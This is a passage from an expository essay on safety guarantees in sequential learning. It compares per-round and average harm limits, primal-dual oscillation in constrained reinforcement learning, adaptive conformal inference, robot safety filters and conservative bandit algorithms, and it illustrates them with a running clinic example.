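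The theory also covers a version in which the verifier checks only a random sample of answers. In a test with 20 replays, there was one violation when the verifier checked every answer and six when it checked 10% or 20% of them. At 10%, the first certificate took about 705 rounds instead of 70. The average share of failures stayed below the limit throughout, but that average would be of little use to a hospital that needs the limit to hold at all times.

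### Alarms instead of certificates

Betting tests can also be used to monitor a model after its release. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor for models that forecast probabilities. It bets against the assumption that the forecasts are as reliable as they were at the start, and it raises an alarm when its winnings reach a threshold. If the forecasts' reliability has not changed, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs.

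Such a monitor reverses the burden of proof used in the clinic's test, where a treatment is presumed unsafe until the data show otherwise and $\delta$ limits the probability of adopting a dangerous one. With the monitor, the model is presumed sound, so $\delta$ limits the probability of a needless alarm, and a model that has become unsafe may stay in use for a long time before the alarm comes. In Farran's tests, detection was competitive with the best existing methods but took much longer when the change affected only some of the cases.

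Even the limit on false alarms holds only if the bets are fair when the model is sound. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) examined such alarm systems on real forecasts, where that condition failed. A set of alternative detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running each monitor on data known to be sound before relying on its guarantee, and it notes that none of the methods it considered limits the damage from responding to a false alarm.

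## Limits on each round and limits on the average

Confidence sequences and betting tests can ensure, with high probability, that a limit holds at all times simultaneously. How much protection this gives also depends on whether the limit applies to each round or to the average. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients. The first 100 get a new treatment that harms 30% of patients, and the other 900 get the default, which harms 2%. The expected number of injuries is 30 + 18 = 48, so the average harm rate is 4.8%. The clinic meets a 5% limit on the average, but it exposes 100 people to six times the permitted risk.

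### Four kinds of limit

Let $g_t$ be the harm rate of the policy for patient $t$, let $G_t = g_1 + \dots + g_t$ be the running total, and let $T$ be the planned number of patients. A limit of $\tau$ can then mean four things:

- **Per-round limit:** $g_t \le \tau$ for every $t$.
- **Running-total limit:** $G_t \le \tau t$ for every $t$.
- **Limit on the final total:** $G_T \le \tau T$.
- **Long-run average limit:** $\bar g \le \tau$, where $\bar g = \limsup_{t\to\infty} G_t/t$. If the average settles down, $\bar g$ is the value it settles at.

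A per-round limit implies the other three, because an average of numbers no greater than $\tau$ is also no greater than $\tau$. A running-total limit implies the limit on the final total, because the final total is the last running total. If the running-total limit holds forever, it also implies the long-run average limit. None of the other implications hold.

| Limit that holds | Limit that fails | Example |
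|---|---|---|
| Running total | Per round | 500 patients at 2%, then 60 at 30%, then 2% again |
| Final total | Running total, per round | 100 patients at 30%, then 900 at 2% |
| Final total | Long-run average | 1,000 patients at 2%, then 8% forever |
| Long-run average | All the others | 1,000 patients at 30%, then 2% forever |

In the first example, the clinic expects 10 injuries among its first 500 patients, when the limit would have allowed 25. The difference of 15 injuries allows it to treat 60 people at a risk 25 percentage points above the limit. In the second example, the running total stays above the limit until patient 934, so any earlier check would have shown a breach.

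No finite number of early patients affects the long-run average, not even a million. A limit on that average doesn't require violations to stop, either. A clinic that gave the 30% treatment to every tenth patient forever would also have an average of 4.8%.

Researchers use all of these limits. The company in Wu and colleagues' example has a running-total limit, under which its losses must never exceed 10% of what the old website would have earned so far. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) illustrates per-round limits with a maximum drug dose at every step, and describes them as much harder to handle than limits on a total.

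### The limit and the confidence are separate choices

Each of the four limits can hold in expectation, pointwise or time-uniformly.

| Limit | In expectation | Pointwise | Time-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per round | $E[g_t] \le \tau$ for every $t$ | $P(g_t \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $t$ | $P(g_t \le \tau \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta$ |
| Running total | $E[G_t] \le \tau t$ for every $t$ | $P(G_t \le \tau t) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $t$ | $P(G_t \le \tau t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta$ |
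| Final total | $E[G_T] \le \tau T$ | $P(G_T \le \tau T) \ge 1-\delta$ | same as pointwise |
| Long-run average | $E[\bar g] \le \tau$ | $P(\bar g \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta$ | same as pointwise |

Being strict in one respect doesn't make up for being lax in the other. The clinic that gives its first 100 patients the 30% treatment meets the limit on the final total with certainty, because lower harm among later patients offsets the harm to the first 100. Another clinic could draw lots once, before its first patient, and give everyone the 30% treatment with probability 10% and the default otherwise. Averaged over the possible histories, its harm rate is 4.8% in every round, so it meets the per-round limit in expectation, but in one history out of ten it harms 30% of all its patients.

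*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit a total and others limit each step, and either kind can hold in expectation or with probability one. The probability here is over randomness while the policy runs, such as its own random choices, so it is additional to the $\delta$ for learning.

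*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much it matters whether a limit on total damage must always hold or only hold on average. In its simplest example, an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is still 5, but one episode in six has no damage, and 13% have more than 10 units.

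A strict enough limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states also limits the probability of ever entering one. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability is at most the expected number of visits, so if that number is at most 0.01, the agent stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 99%. The converse fails, because an agent that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes might remain there for 1,000 steps, and the expected number of visits would then be 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that, with a suitable cost function, a limit on the expected total implies a probabilistic limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

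### How a penalty makes a policy swing

Most safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP, the agent's actions affect which state it moves to next, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a limit. The cost has the same structure as the reward, so an algorithm can add the two together. Wachi and colleagues attribute the formulation's popularity to this mathematical convenience, which does not show that the total cost is the right quantity to limit.

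Primal-dual methods exploit this convenience. They replace the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ on harm and look for a policy with a high value of

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(g(\pi) - \tau\big),$$

where $r(\pi)$ is the expected reward. In each round $k$, the algorithm goes through three steps.

1. It uses the current policy $\pi_k$ and measures or estimates its harm rate.
2. It raises the penalty if the harm rate was above the limit and lowers it if the rate was below, by setting $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(g(\pi_k) - \tau)\big)$ with a step size $\eta$.
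3. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high reward after subtracting the penalty. With a single situation, the new probability of action $a$ is proportional to $\pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta\,(r(a) - \lambda_k h(a))}$, where $h(a)$ is the action's harm rate.

To see what can go wrong, suppose as before that the default cures 60% of patients and harms 2%, while the new treatment cures 70% and harms 8%. The best policy within the 5% limit chooses between them by a fair coin toss, curing 65% and harming 5%. The new treatment cures 10 points more than the default and harms 6 points more, so its penalized reward is higher when $\lambda$ is below 10/6, or about 1.67.

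A simpler related method, the dual method, switches to the best policy for the current penalty in every round. Suppose each round is a month and the penalty $\lambda$ starts just below 1.67. Everyone gets the new treatment in the first month, and the harm rate is 3 points too high. The penalty therefore rises above 1.67, and everyone gets the default in the second month. The harm rate is then 3 points too low, so the penalty falls back to its starting value and the cycle repeats. The averages are optimal, at 5% harmed and 65% cured, but every other month is unsafe and the algorithm never chooses the coin toss.

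This alternation matters when a round lasts for months, and most of all when the clinic stops learning and keeps the last policy, which may be the one that harms 8%. If each round covered a single patient, the alternation would differ little from tossing a coin.

A primal-dual method changes the policy gradually, but this can lengthen the swings instead of removing them. The penalty rises for as long as the policy is unsafe, so it is highest when the policy gets back to the limit, and it then pushes the policy far into over-caution. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an example with two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, the second earns nothing, and the policy must choose the second at least 70% of the time. With the paper's settings for a standard primal-dual method, starting from an even mix and no penalty, the policy almost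 always chooses the first action for nearly 50 rounds. It then almost always chooses the second for nearly 120 rounds, and the cycle repeats. The average over a cycle is close to the required mix, although almost no single policy is.

The standard theory covers only this average. It typically guarantees that a mixture policy, which picks one of the past policies at random, is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. Lu and colleagues object that a developer would have to store every policy, and that the limit holds only in expectation over the random pick, so the policy she draws may violate it badly.

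### Regret with and without cancellation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, pointed out that the usual measure of violations allows errors to cancel. Over $K$ rounds, the two ways to add up violations are

$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(g(\pi_k) - \tau\big), \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ g(\pi_k) - \tau\big).$$

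After 60 months, the clinic that alternates between treatments has a weak sum of zero and a strong sum of 30 × 3 = 90 percentage points. With 100 patients a month, the strong sum corresponds to 90 expected injuries above the limit during the unsafe months. Regret cancels in the same way, because an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one, which makes its regret negative.

Efroni and colleagues found algorithms whose strong sums grow only like $\sqrt{K}$, but these algorithms solve a linear program in every episode, which can be too slow for large problems. For the faster dual and primal-dual methods, they could prove such a bound only for the weak sum. They left open whether stronger guarantees were possible for these faster methods.

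Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, show that they are, for a modified primal-dual method. The ordinary methods fall short because they swing around the best policy without settling on it, not because the proofs are too weak. The remedy is regularisation, which adds two terms with a small weight $\kappa$. One rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, so that it does not jump to an extreme. The other shrinks the penalty a little in every round:

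$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\kappa)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,(g(\pi_k) - \tau)\big).$$

(The algorithm also caps the penalty.) The effect resembles friction on a pendulum. The swings become smaller, and the policy approaches a single solution.

That solution belongs to a slightly different problem and may be slightly unsafe, so $\kappa$ has to be small, which makes progress slow. Müller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the strong sum grows at most like $K^{0.93}$. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks, but halving the bound on this average takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes. It would take four times as many if the bound on the sum were $\sqrt{K}$.

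With any such bound $R$ on the strong sum, at most $R/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. This makes most episodes nearly safe in the long run, but it doesn't protect any particular episode. Müller and colleagues accept this because an agent without prior knowledge can't know that an action is unsafe before trying it.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier algorithm that achieves $\sqrt{K}$ for the strong sum. It assumes a policy that is known to be strictly within the limit, such as driving a car slowly enough that it never leaves the track. The agent follows this policy until it has learned enough about its surroundings. It then uses a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which stops the swings but takes more computation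 in each episode.

### What the experiments show

The 2024 paper tested regularisation in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The researchers made the reward and the safety requirement conflict, because otherwise the limit would be easy to meet and the methods would not oscillate. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the regularised version's violations shrank over time. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the ordinary method's oscillations but not their size.

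The ordinary method looked better than its safer competitor when measured by the weak sum, so a researcher who reported only that measure would have recommended the wrong algorithm. The results are averages over five runs with the best of six settings for each method. They show that cancellation can occur in practice, but they don't measure how common it is. The researchers chose their settings by experiment because a benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear with the settings from the theorem.

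Lu and colleagues aim for a final policy that is good by itself. The number of policy updates their regularised method needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the limit grows like $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for the 2024 method on a somewhat different type of problem. Ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 updates instead of 10 billion for $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. In the two-action problem and two small grid worlds, their method settled without swings. However, they chose each method's settings in the grid worlds by looking for a final policy that met the limit almost exactly, which a developer could not do without knowing the true costs.

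### Adaptive conformal inference

The same feedback occurs in prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which fails when a market crashes or a robot enters unfamiliar terrain. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this with a single adjustable number. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, for example 10%. At time $t$, the method builds its set of possible answers for a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, observes whether the set missed the true answer ($e_t = 1$) or not ($e_t = 0$), and updates

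$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t).$$

A miss lowers the working rate, so the next sets are larger, and a hit raises it slightly.

The share of misses approaches $\alpha$ whatever the data are. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set and must miss, so the rate goes back down. Hence $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_t (\alpha - e_t)$, and therefore

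$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.005, as in the paper's experiments, and a starting rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

This bound holds at all times with certainty, not just with probability at least $1-\delta$, but it limits only an average. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a method can achieve the right long-run share without learning anything about the data. For instance, it could return every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time.

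Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of stock prices. Its coverage over moving windows of about two years stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed rate failed. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Coverage can still be poor in some weeks even when the two-year average is close to 90%. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make the method alternate between sets that are too small and sets that are too large.

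A very tight limit on the average can make single predictions worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) considers methods that must keep the share of misses within about $T^{-\beta}$ of the target after every number of predictions $T$, whatever the data. When the data are well behaved, the unavoidable gap between each prediction's true coverage and the target, added up over $T$ predictions, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for $\beta$ up to 1/2, which is no worse than without the requirement. For larger $\beta$ it grows like $T^\beta$.

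Luck alone makes the share of misses vary. If every prediction had a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses in 10,000 predictions would have a standard deviation of 30. A method that must stay closer than that to 1,000 misses has to compensate for past luck by being too cautious after a bad run and too careless after a good one. A safety limit usually forbids only too many misses. According to the version of the theorem with separate bounds on each side, such a one-sided limit does not force the method to compensate in this way.

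### A safety filter for robots

A safety filter lets a robot pursue its task but hands control to a more cautious policy when the next action looks dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses adaptive conformal inference to decide when to switch. The filter predicts a safety score for the next action, subtracts a margin for error, and switches if the result is below a threshold. After each step, it compares the predicted score with a new estimate and counts an error if the prediction was too high by more than the margin. Errors lead to wider margins.

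Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft rather than hard: in the long run, at most a share $\alpha$ of the steps are errors. In their first experiment, the target was 20% and the step size 0.05, so a step without an error raises the working rate by 0.01 and an error lowers it by 0.04. Starting from 20%, 80 steps without an error bring the rate to 100%, where the filter uses almost no margin. In the worst case, the filter could then make about 25 errors in a row before it had to hand over control. A long run without errors can therefore be followed by a long series of errors, during which a car could easily crash.

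The filter did much better than this worst case. In a simulated car with randomly disturbed speed and steering, the task policy alone spent an average of 17.8 of about 600 steps in states rated unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 3.4 steps, and the adaptive filter reduced it to 2.4. In a harder simulation with 1,000 steps, the task policy averaged 287 unsafe steps, the fixed filter 140, and the adaptive filter between 20 and 54, depending on the target. Both filters also reduced the number of goals reached per run in the harder simulation from about six to about one.

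In these counts, "unsafe" means unsafe according to the learned safety score, which can be wrong. The cautious policy also has no guarantee of its own. Huriot and colleagues also suggest using the filter over a series of tasks, so that the early ones calibrate it for the later ones. Most of the errors then happen in the early tasks, which is acceptable if a robot bumps into boxes in a warehouse but much less so if it is carrying passengers.

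### When harms can offset each other

An average or a total is the right limit when the harms add up to a single total and later rounds can offset earlier ones. Efroni and colleagues mention bandit problems with a fixed budget, in which learning stops when the money runs out. An advertiser with such a budget has no reason to limit each day's spending separately. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network whose average connectivity must exceed a target. If the same users get better service in the evening after a poor morning, enforcing the target every minute might reduce total traffic without helping anyone.

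This reasoning fails when harm is irreversible. Müller and colleagues remark that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having crashed into a wall. The later rounds may also never take place. Wachi and colleagues note that many algorithms assume an agent can always get from any state to any other, which is false for a robot that has destroyed itself. A clinic that treats its first 100 patients at 30% and has to close after patient 500 ends with an average of 7.6%, because it never reaches the later safe rounds that were supposed to bring the average down.

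A limit on the average also fails to protect individuals when each round affects a different person. The 100 patients at 30% get no benefit from the 900 at 2%. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use a per-round limit for this reason. In every round, the expected reward must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would give. If the default cures 60% of patients and $\alpha$ is 10%, every patient must get a treatment with a cure rate of at least 54%. They write that experiments under this limit do no harm to any single patient's health. This is an overstatement, because the limit applies only to the expected result.

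A per-round limit changes who bears the risk but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of injuries. A clinic that gave all 1,000 patients a treatment with a 5% harm rate would comply with the limit and expect 50 injuries, two more than the clinic that began at 30%. A defender of a limit on the average could point out that if patients arrive in random order and don't know their place in it, each faces the same 4.8% risk beforehand. But the clinic knows when it is treating its first hundred patients, and an honest doctor would have to tell them that their risk is 30%.

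For medical treatment, I would therefore start with a per-round limit and add a limit on the total if the number of injuries also matters. For example, the clinic could require that no policy harms more than 5% of patients and that the average over the year is at most 3%. The limit on the average would give the clinic a reason to move on from a barely acceptable treatment, and the per-round limit would stop it from exposing a few patients to very high risk to do so.

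## Algorithms that stay within the limit from the first round, and what this costs

A learner that may never exceed a limit needs a safe default action, because it has to make its first choice without any data. Under a running-total limit, using the default also makes room to try other actions later. The default harms 2% of patients, so with a limit of 5%, each patient on it leaves 3 percentage points of the allowance unused. In the worst case, the new treatment harms everyone, and one patient on it would exceed the limit by 95 points. After 32 patients on the default, the clinic has 96 unused points, so it can give the new treatment to patient 33 and be sure of staying within the limit.

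### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Conservative UCB. It modifies UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward, so that actions with little data get tried. The limit concerns lost reward instead of harm. If the default has mean reward $\mu_0$ and the learner may lose at most a share $\alpha$ of it, the budget after round $t$ is

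$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

and it must never be negative. Each round with the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. With $\alpha = 0$ it would add nothing, and a learner that knew nothing about the other actions could never afford to try one. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. An algorithm that stays within a constant of one fixed action's total reward will generally have a regret proportional to $T$ against some other action, unless the default is itself a policy that sometimes tries every action.

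The learner can't calculate $Z_t$, because it doesn't know the mean rewards of the $K$ alternatives. In each round, Conservative UCB therefore works with a lower bound:

1. It sets both confidence bounds for the default to $\mu_0$, which it knows.
2. For each alternative $i$, with average reward $\hat\mu_i$ over $s$ tries, it calculates a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)/s}$. The upper bound is $\hat\mu_i$ plus the margin. The lower bound $\lambda_i$ is $\hat\mu_i$ minus the margin, or zero if that is negative.
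3. It proposes the action $J$ with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would.
4. It calculates the lowest budget it could have after playing $J$,
$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{a_s} + \lambda_J - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$
5. If $\xi_t \ge 0$, it plays $J$. Otherwise it plays the default.

The fourth step also applies the current lower bounds to all earlier rounds, so if an alternative turns out to be good, the learner gets credit for having tried it earlier.

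Suppose the default cures 60% of patients, the clinic may lose at most 10% of these cures, and there is one new treatment. Each patient on the default adds 0.06 to the budget. The new treatment's lower bound is zero at first, so each use subtracts 0.54 from the budget.

| Patient | Earlier patients on default / new | Certain cures | Required cures | $\xi_t$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 | default |
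| 9 | 8 / 0 | 4.80 | 4.86 | −0.06 | default |
| 10 | 9 / 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0 | new |
| 11 | 9 / 1 | 5.40 | 5.94 | −0.54 | default |
| 20 | 18 / 1 | 10.80 | 10.80 | 0 | new |

"Certain cures" means the expected number of cures that the lower bounds guarantee. Exactly one patient in ten gets the new treatment while the lower bound is zero. This resembles a test on 10% of a website's traffic, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies.

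If the new treatment cures a steady 70% of patients and $\delta$ = 5%, the lower bound on its cure rate rises above zero after 63 tries, around patient 630. From then on, the clinic needs to give fewer patients the default between tries, and the earlier tries also count for more. After about 1,680 patients, of whom about 1,120 received the default, the clinic can use the new treatment for every later patient.

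If all the confidence bounds are correct, $\xi_t$ never exceeds the true budget, so an exploring round leaves the budget at zero or more, and a default round can only increase it. The limit therefore holds in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### The price of the budget

With the same probability, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

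where $L$ grows like $\ln(KT/\delta)$. The first term is what ordinary UCB would lose anyway. The second is the price of the limit, and it hardly grows with $T$.

The second term is the total reward lost in default rounds. Let $\Delta_0$ be the loss in each one. UCB stops choosing a bad alternative after a limited number of tries, and good alternatives eventually restore the budget they use. Each alternative therefore reduces the certified budget by at most about $L/\Delta_0$ in total. Each default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, so about $KL/(\Delta_0\alpha\mu_0)$ default rounds are enough to offset the reductions from all $K$ alternatives. At a loss of $\Delta_0$ each, these rounds lose about $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in total.

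A simpler method, Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has built up enough slack under the limit to absorb $R$, the worst regret that UCB could have in the whole run, then switches to UCB. This takes $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ default rounds. The limit then multiplies the regret bound by up to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or about 17 for the clinic, instead of adding a nearly fixed amount as it does for Conservative UCB. If the clinic had a hundred times as many patients, BudgetFirst would need roughly ten times as many default rounds at the start, while Conservative UCB would still need about 1,120.

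No algorithm can avoid the added term entirely. Suppose an alternative differs from the default by $\Delta$. The learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ tries to find out whether it is better or worse, and if it is worse, these tries lose about $1/\Delta$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner may lose only $\alpha\mu_0T$ in total. If $\Delta$ is about $1/(\alpha\mu_0T)$ or smaller, enough tries could exceed this limit, so the learner has to stay mostly with the default. If the alternative is better, the learner then loses about $\Delta T$, which can be as large as about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\max\{\sqrt{KT}, K/(\alpha\mu_0)\}$, so Conservative UCB is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

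"Optimal" refers only to how the regret grows. For our clinic with 10,000 patients, the lower bound is about 14 lost cures, and the detailed version of the upper bound is about 6,100. Never trying the new treatment would lose only 1,000. In the run above, the 1,120 default rounds lose 112 cures, so the algorithm does far better than its upper bound.

The lower bound assumes a limit only on the expected total after the last round. Letting a learner exceed the limit before then therefore doesn't improve the worst-case order of regret, though it can reduce regret a lot in practice. Wu and colleagues simulated a default with mean reward 0.5, one better alternative (0.6) and three worse ones (0.4). Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that respects only the final limit, had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore in the early rounds, but it broke the running-total limit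 in those rounds.

### A limit on every round

Under a per-round limit, earlier safe rounds can't make up for an unsafe one. Pacchiano and colleagues note that an ordinary bandit learner is stuck under such a limit. It can't learn an action's cost without trying it, and the first try may already break the limit. Using the default provides no information about the other actions.

The problem becomes solvable when actions are related. Suppose the clinic can add any fraction of a new drug's full dose to the default treatment, and the harm rate rises linearly from 2% without the drug to 8% at the full dose. The clinic knows the rise is linear but not how steep it is. If its data show that the full dose adds at most 30 points of harm, it can safely use a tenth of the dose, since 2% + 3% = 5%. Patients who receive that dose then provide data about the slope. Once the clinic has lowered its upper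 bound to 10 points, it can use three tenths of the dose. The highest dose that is actually safe is half the full dose, and the clinic approaches it from below.

Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LC-LUCB, does this for actions that a list of $d$ numbers describes, where mean reward and mean cost are both linear in these numbers. It requires that everything on the straight line between the default and any other action is also available. In each round, it does the following:

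1. It estimates the reward and cost of every action from the data so far, with confidence bounds that hold in all rounds together.
2. It keeps only the actions whose highest plausible cost is within the limit $\tau$. The default always remains, because its cost $c_0$ is known.
3. Among these, it plays the action with the highest plausible reward.

The algorithm is pessimistic about cost, which keeps it safe, and optimistic about reward, which makes it explore. But the best allowed action may not yet be provably safe, and the algorithm then has to settle for a point on the line between the default and that action. If the cost estimate for the best allowed action could be wrong by $w$ in either direction, the algorithm can certainly go a share

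$$\gamma = \frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w}$$

of the way. With a gap of 3 points between the default's cost and the limit, and $w$ = 1 point, that is 60%.

Rewards range up to 1 and the default earns $r_0$, so stopping short loses at most $(1-\gamma)(1-r_0)$, which is less than

$$2w\,\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}.$$

The ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ is the rate at which uncertainty about cost turns into lost reward. LC-LUCB compensates by making its confidence bounds for reward wider by a factor of one plus twice this ratio, so that it still explores towards actions it can't yet play. Its regret is of the order of

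$$\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\, d\sqrt{T},$$

ignoring logarithms. For a default that cures 60% and harms 2%, the ratio is 0.4/0.03, or about 13. If the default harmed 4%, the ratio would be 40. (One sentence in the paper says that a smaller ratio makes learning harder, but its own bound shows the opposite.) A good default therefore needs more than a harm rate just below the limit. The safer it is, the larger the first steps away from it can be.

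Small steps also slow learning, because the effect of a tiny dose is hard to distinguish from chance. If the gap $\tau-c_0$ is ten times smaller, the first steps are ten times smaller too, and learning the slope equally well takes about a hundred times as many observations. This is consistent with Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound, which is of order $\max\{d\sqrt{T},\ (1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2\}$. For the clinic, the second expression with its constant is about 21 lost cures in a long run when the gap is 3 points, and about 2,100 when it is 0.3 points.

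The straight line is a strong assumption. If a drug is harmless at low doses and dangerous above some threshold, data from low doses will lead the algorithm to underestimate the risk of higher doses, and its guarantee no longer applies.

### Mixing actions instead of doses

Pacchiano and colleagues also study a limit "in expectation", where the expectation is over the policy's random choice of action, not over data sets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner uses has an average cost within the limit, even if some of its actions alone would exceed it.

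This makes ordinary bandits solvable, because the clinic can vary the probability of giving the new treatment instead of varying the dose. Even if the new treatment might harm everyone, the clinic can give it to each patient with a probability of 3%, which keeps the expected harm rate to at most $0.97 \times 2\% + 0.03 \times 100\% = 4.94\%$. Once the clinic has shown that the new treatment harms at most 10% of patients, it can raise the probability to 37.5%. At the true harm rate of 8%, the probability could reach 50%.

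The regret bound has the same order as before. Randomizing between the default and any other policy gives the straight line that LC-LUCB requires, so the same proof works with average actions in place of single ones. For an ordinary bandit with $K$ actions, the regret is at most of order $(1+(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0))\sqrt{KT}$, and some optimal policy mixes at most two actions.

The relaxed limit allows mixtures of treatments, the best of which cures 65%. The best single treatment within the 5% limit is the default, which cures 60%. Regret in each version is relative to a different benchmark, so equal regret bounds don't mean equal numbers of cures.

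### Splitting a risky choice

Some problems have a safe starting point even before anyone has tried any of the actions. In Hou and colleagues' advertising example, the learner chooses at most a fixed number of items per round, and the sum of their variances must stay below a limit. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no item has a variance above 0.25. With a limit of 0.6, any two items are safe together.

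The algorithm, PASCombUCB, first picks the most promising set that might be safe. If it can't yet prove that the set is safe, it splits the set into provably safe parts and plays them in consecutive rounds. In one experiment, the best three items have variances of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.04, for a total of 0.52. At first the algorithm's upper bound on each variance is 0.25, for a total of 0.75, so it plays two items in one round and the third in the next. Once the upper bounds add up to less than the limit of 0.6, it plays all three together.

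The split collects the same data as the full set would, but it takes two rounds to earn the reward of one. Checking safety requires these extra rounds. In the experiment, regret rose steeply at first and levelled off after about 400,000 rounds. The number of extra rounds grows with the inverse square of the distance between a set's variance and the limit, and in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$. Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% therefore multiplies it by only about 2.3, but Hou and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ has to shrink exponentially with the number of rounds $T$, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

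### Where the caution comes from

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested how much of Conservative UCB's extra regret comes from the limit itself. When they gave the algorithm the true budget, which no real learner has, its regret fell almost to that of ordinary UCB. Most of the extra regret therefore came from loose estimates of the budget.

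Our clinic example shows the same effect. The margins in Conservative UCB allow for rewards with a standard deviation of 1. A patient is either cured or not, so margins half as wide would also be valid. The clinic would then need to use the default for about 220 patients instead of 1,120.

Garcelon and colleagues improved the algorithm in two ways. The original adds up separate lower bounds for each action, as if all the estimates could be too high at once. The new one subtracts a single margin from the total reward it has observed. For ten actions tried equally often, this margin is about a third as wide as the original's separate margins combined. The new algorithm also looks for another action when UCB's first choice is too risky, instead of returning straight to the default. This action must fit within the budget and have a chance of being better than the default.

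They tested the changes on 70 random problems with ten actions, a million rounds and an allowed loss of 5%, and reported results for the problem where their method gained least. The first change alone reduced regret by 43%, the second alone by 12%, and both together by 51%. In a test on real joke ratings, the version for linear rewards had less than half the regret of its predecessor. But the proven bounds are of the same order as before.

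Estimates become even looser if the default's performance is uncertain. Suppose the clinic knows only that the default cures between 50% and 70% of patients, and it considers an alternative that is in fact identical. If the clinic estimates the two cure rates separately, it compares the alternative's worst case, 50%, with 90% of the default's best case, which is 63%, and rejects the alternative. But because the two rates are equal, the alternative achieves at least 90% of the default's rate, whatever that rate is.

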